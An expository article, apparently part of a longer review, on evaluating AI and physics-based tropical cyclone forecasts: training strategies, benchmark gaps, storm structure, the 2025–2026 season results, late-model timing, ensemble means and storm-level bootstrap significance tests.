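ECMWF's AIFS had the same strengths and weakness when it became operational in 2025. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, AIFS's medium-range errors for most weather variables were typically 5% to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system. Its cyclone position errors were also substantially lower, but its intensity errors were generally larger.

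### The same model trained in three ways

AI models differ in many respects, so it is hard to tell why their rankings change. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* by training three versions of a model similar to AIFS. All three first learned from ERA5 to predict the weather six hours ahead. One had no further training. The other two continued training on ECMWF's operational analyses, one of them with *rollout*.

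In rollout, the model uses each six-hour forecast as the starting point for the next, and training reduces the average error over the whole sequence, here up to 72 hours. Small features are hard to place three days ahead, so this procedure pushes the model further toward smoothing them out.

Philippé's team scored the models' cyclone forecasts against best tracks for 2022–2024. They also calculated the anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-hPa surface in the northern hemisphere. Compared with ECMWF's physics-based model, the results were:

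| Training | 500-hPa anomaly correlation | Cyclone position | Cyclone central pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | worse as lead time increased | similar | much too weak from 12 hours |
| Further training with rollout | much better, especially at long lead times | much better | clearly worse |
| Further training without rollout | better, but by less | most of the improvement kept | similar, then better after 36 hours |

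Of the last two versions, the one with rollout scores better on anomaly correlation but worse on central pressure. The difference in predicted pressure was large for Cyclone Mocha in May 2023. In forecasts made four days ahead, the version without rollout predicted a central pressure of 946 hPa, and the observed value was 944 hPa. The physics-based model predicted 959 hPa and the version with rollout predicted 971 hPa.

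The experiment also limits how much of the weakness the grid or squared error could explain. The versions with and without rollout had similar grids and were both trained to minimise squared error, but only one made storms much too weak.

A model can also get better at forecasting storm intensity without getting worse at forecasting weather fields. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaYu-TC*, gave their global AI model extra training on strong winds and low pressure. Its general weather scores were comparable to those of two other AI models, FuXi and FengWu, for most variables, but its five-day errors in maximum wind were about 8% lower than FuXi's and 22% lower than FengWu's. The sample had only 16 storms, all from the western North Pacific in 2023.

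### A benchmark that fills in missing forecasts

*TCBench* compares AI and physics-based models on storms from 2023, up to five days ahead. It does not score gridded fields, but its developers note that several AI models already beat leading physics-based models on selected fields. The storm results were less favourable to AI. The AI model AIFS had the lowest average position error after the first day, but the US physics-based ensemble had the best CRPS for position and was slightly ahead on intensity.

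Most models, whether AI or physics-based, also had little or no ability to predict rapid intensification. The exception was Pangu-Weather after a second AI system had corrected its intensity forecasts. The corrected version had some success two to four days ahead, and its overall intensity forecasts were about as good as the US ensemble's or better.

These rankings partly reflect how often each model supplied a forecast. When a forecast is missing, *TCBench* substitutes persistence, which assumes that the storm stays where it was with the same strength. For a storm moving at 15 km/h in a straight line, this gives a position error of 720 km after two days. Suppose one model has an average error of 120 km but supplies only 90% of forecasts, while another has an average error of 150 km and supplies 98%. After persistence replaces the missing forecasts, their average errors become 180 km and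 161 km, so the second model ranks higher even though the forecasts it supplied were less accurate.

The developers attribute much of AIFS's lead to its fewer gaps. Gaps may also help explain a conflict with results from Alet and colleagues. In *TCBench*, WeatherNext Cyclones, listed as FNv3, was among the AI models that did worse than the US ensemble on position CRPS. Alet's team found that WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller position errors than the same ensemble, but they used only cases in which all the models had a storm. The two comparisons also used different scores and sets of storms, so gaps may not fully explain the conflict.

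### Storms with the wrong structure

A forecast can have a good track and a reasonable maximum wind but still contain an unrealistic storm. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study by Weng, Gori and colleagues of about 200 storms in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific from 2020 to 2025. They ran the AI models Pangu-Weather and Aurora on storms outside the models' training periods and compared the results with ERA5.

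Aurora and Pangu-Weather both predicted tracks and landfall locations well, but Aurora matched the intensities in ERA5 more closely. The field scores rank the two models the same way. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* reports that Aurora beat Pangu-Weather for every variable and height. But both models made the inner core of storms too large, and their winds did not fit their pressure fields, particularly near the centre.

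In a mature storm, the wind and pressure should approximately satisfy *gradient wind balance*:

$$\frac{V^2}{r}+fV=\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r}$$

Here $V$ is the wind around the storm at distance $r$ from the centre, $p$ is the pressure, $\rho$ is the density of the air, and $f$ represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. Near the centre of a strong storm the first term dominates, so the wind depends on the square root of the pressure gradient. If the gradient halves, the wind should fall by about 29%. If blurring in a model halves both the gradient and the wind, the wind is therefore too light for the pressure. Blurring may explain part of the imbalance, although the Rice account does not identify a cause.

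ERA5's own storms are too weak, and its coarse grid tends to spread out their inner cores, so the models' cores are probably even more oversized relative to real storms. The study of sudden-turning typhoons points to a similar problem. Of the models it tested, Pangu-Weather was the worst at reproducing the relationship between wind and the height of pressure surfaces.

### The 2025 season

Physics-based models also ranked differently for position and intensity in the official 2025 results. The table gives average Atlantic errors from the homogeneous sample of Cangialosi and colleagues. HAFS is the US regional hurricane model.

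| Forecast | Position, 48 h | Position, 120 h | Wind, 48 h | Wind, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 91 km | 312 km | 13.1 knots | 20.4 knots |
| WeatherNext Cyclones, ensemble mean | 77 km | 321 km | 12.3 knots | 21.9 knots |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 121 km | 323 km | 24.3 knots | 35.3 knots |
| HAFS, version A | 133 km | 334 km | 15.5 knots | 21.8 knots |
| GFS | 146 km | 671 km | 20.2 knots | 32.2 knots |
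| Climatology and persistence | 354 km | 794 km | 22.9 knots | 37.3 knots |

At 48 hours, ECMWF's model placed storms more accurately than HAFS or the GFS, but its wind errors were larger than theirs and slightly larger than the baseline's.

WeatherNext Cyclones did well on both position and wind in the Atlantic, but only on position in the eastern North Pacific. Its five-day position error there was 162 km, compared with 302 km for HAFS, but its wind error was 16.7 knots, compared with 12.0 for HAFS. These figures come from only 49 forecasts.

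The contrast was even sharper for ECMWF's AI model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model had lower track errors than the official forecasts in 2025 but no skill in predicting intensity. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction that later cut the model's average wind error by almost two-thirds. The correction left the weather fields unchanged, so scores computed from those fields could not have detected the improvement.

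### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, presents preliminary 2026 results compiled by James Franklin, a former National Hurricane Center branch chief, for storms up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. At five days, its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. For intensity, it was about level with the official forecasts, and the best results came from HCCA, a consensus that corrects for the past biases of its component models.

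Isaias struck Destin, Florida, in October as a Category 2 hurricane. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Google DeepMind's ensembles had the best energy scores for position. The AI ensembles from ECMWF and the United States came next, well ahead of the physics-based ensembles from both.

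More than three days ahead, Google DeepMind's forecasts had the time of landfall right to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late.

Some of the people who evaluate WeatherNext Cyclones also co-wrote the paper about it. They include HurriLab's founder Wallace Hogsett, Franklin, and two people who co-wrote the official 2025 report, Cangialosi and Martinez. This overlap is a reason to check the results rather than dismiss them, because track errors are simple to recalculate from public forecasts and best tracks.

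### What one storm or one season can show

The Isaias forecasts are good evidence that the physics-based ensembles made a serious error in that storm. They are much weaker evidence about how the models compare in general, because every forecast concerned the same weather pattern, and a model that handled that pattern well would do well in run after run.

Different models did well on other storms from 2025. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* lists a version of HAFS among the best track models for Hurricane Erin, although HAFS was well behind the leaders at 48 hours over the whole season. For Hurricane Melissa, NOAA found that Google DeepMind's model was the best, with the official forecasts close behind. The official track forecasts for Imelda had large errors but the intensity forecasts were excellent, so even for a single storm, the assessment can depend on whether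 track or intensity is scored.

A full season gives a better comparison, but the ranking can still differ between oceans. In the Atlantic in 2025, Canada's global model had a five-day position error of 333 km, about half the GFS's 671 km. In the eastern North Pacific, the GFS did better, with an error of 295 km against the Canadian model's 395 km.

Scores from different seasons are also hard to compare, because the storms change as well as the forecasts. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports record track accuracy at every lead time in the Atlantic in 2024. The official forecasts set no records there in 2025, but the forecasting system had not necessarily become worse. Comparing two models on the same storms avoids this problem, although the result applies most directly to similar storms.

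### Forecasts that arrive too late

The National Hurricane Center issues its forecast for 12 UTC at 15 UTC, but the GFS run that starts at 12 UTC is not ready until about 16 UTC. Forecasters call such a model *late*, and they call the shifted version of its previous run, which they use instead, *early*. If $\mathbf{x}_{\text{late}}$ is the forecast position from the 06 UTC run and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{obs}}$ the observed one, the early forecast for $\tau$ hours after 12 UTC is

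$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{early}}(\tau)=\mathbf{x}_{\text{late}}(\tau+6)+\left[\mathbf{x}_{\text{obs}}(0)-\mathbf{x}_{\text{late}}(6)\right]$$

If the older run has the storm 40 km too far west at 12 UTC, the procedure shifts every later position 40 km east. It also smooths the forecast. If the 06 UTC run is missing, forecasters can use one that is 12 hours old.

AI models run in minutes, but they are late too, because they have to wait for an analysis. Comparing a late model with the official forecast gives the model newer information. In the 2025 Atlantic season, official position errors grew by about 12 km for every six hours of lead time around day two. A six-hour advantage therefore made nearly as much difference as the 14 km by which WeatherNext Cyclones beat the official forecasts at 48 hours. That 14 km comparison is fair because the official report uses early versions of the models.

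Allen and colleagues compared late versions of AIFS-TC and WeatherNext Cyclones with the official intensity forecasts, which they acknowledge slightly disadvantaged the official forecasts. They retrained their system with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change. Comparisons of gridded fields also usually match runs by start time, so finishing hours sooner doesn't improve a model's score.

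### Ensemble means and single forecasts

An ensemble mean has an advantage over a single forecast, even when both come from the same model. Suppose the real storm is as likely to follow any member's path as any other's, and positions scatter around their average with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared error of one member averages $2\sigma^2$, because the member and the real storm both differ from the average. For the mean of $N$ members, it is only

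$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 50 members, the root-mean-square error of the mean is about 29% lower than that of one member, without any improvement in the model.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the mean of the US ensemble had a five-day position error of 356 km, against 671 km for the single GFS forecast. But in the eastern North Pacific, the ensemble mean was slightly worse, at 306 km against 295 km. The advantage of averaging depends on the ensemble and the storms, so subtracting a fixed percentage from WeatherNext Cyclones' lead over single forecasts would not correct for it.

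Alet and colleagues accept that ensemble means have this advantage, but point out that forecasters use them alongside single forecasts. To compare the ensembles themselves, they also used the CRPS and the energy score. These scores need a correction for ensemble size. If the members and the real storm come from the same distribution, the usual energy score is about 10% worse for 10 members than for a very large ensemble, and 2% worse for 50. The *fair* version removes this difference by dividing the sum of the distances between members by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$.

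### Many forecasts of the same few storms

Significance tests have to allow for the errors that successive forecasts of one storm share. DeMaria's team treated forecasts less than 18 hours apart as related, which reduces the effective sample size. Alet and colleagues and Allen and colleagues instead used a *bootstrap* that resamples whole storms:

1. A program draws storms at random from the sample until it has as many as before, so some storms appear more than once and others not at all.
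2. It includes all the forecasts of each chosen storm and recalculates the average difference between the two systems.
3. It repeats this many times, Alet's team 1,000 times, to see how much the result varies.

Suppose systems A and B each forecast four storms, 15 times per storm. A beats B by 80 km in every forecast of one storm and loses by 10 km in every forecast of the other three, so A is 12.5 km better on average. If the program resamples the 60 forecasts individually, A comes out worse less than 1% of the time, so its advantage looks secure even though it depends on a single storm. If the program resamples whole storms instead, it leaves out that storm about 32% of the time, and A then comes out worse.

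Even resampling by storm can give unrealistically narrow ranges when there are very few storms. In one comparison, Allen's team had Category 5 data from only two storms, so they also resampled blocks of start times within each storm. For rapid intensification, AIFS-TC had an average wind error of 20.9 knots, with a 95% range from 14.8 to 29.3. WeatherNext Cyclones' error was 23.8 knots, and the difference was not statistically significant.

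Overlapping ranges alone would not have answered that question. Two systems often forecast the same storms poorly, so both averages can vary widely from one set of storms to another while the difference between them stays steady. The bootstrap should therefore recalculate the difference on each set of storms, as Allen and colleagues did.

Another simple check is to count the storms that each system forecasts better. Hou and colleagues added a finer regional model to their global one, and the complete system beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on maximum wind for 9 of 16 storms and on central pressure for 12. If the systems were equally good and the storms independent, one or the other would win at least 9 storms about 80% of the time and at least 12 about 8% of the time. The pressure result is stronger evidence, but neither is conclusive.

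Gridded fields provide far more data than cyclone tracks, because every start time in the year contributes weather from the whole globe. Alet's team considered one year enough for their field scores but used several years for cyclones. A small improvement can therefore be statistically clear in the field scores while the track errors are still too noisy to confirm it. If one season's track errors reverse the ranking of two systems, the reason may be the small number of storms rather than a real conflict between the two kinds of score.
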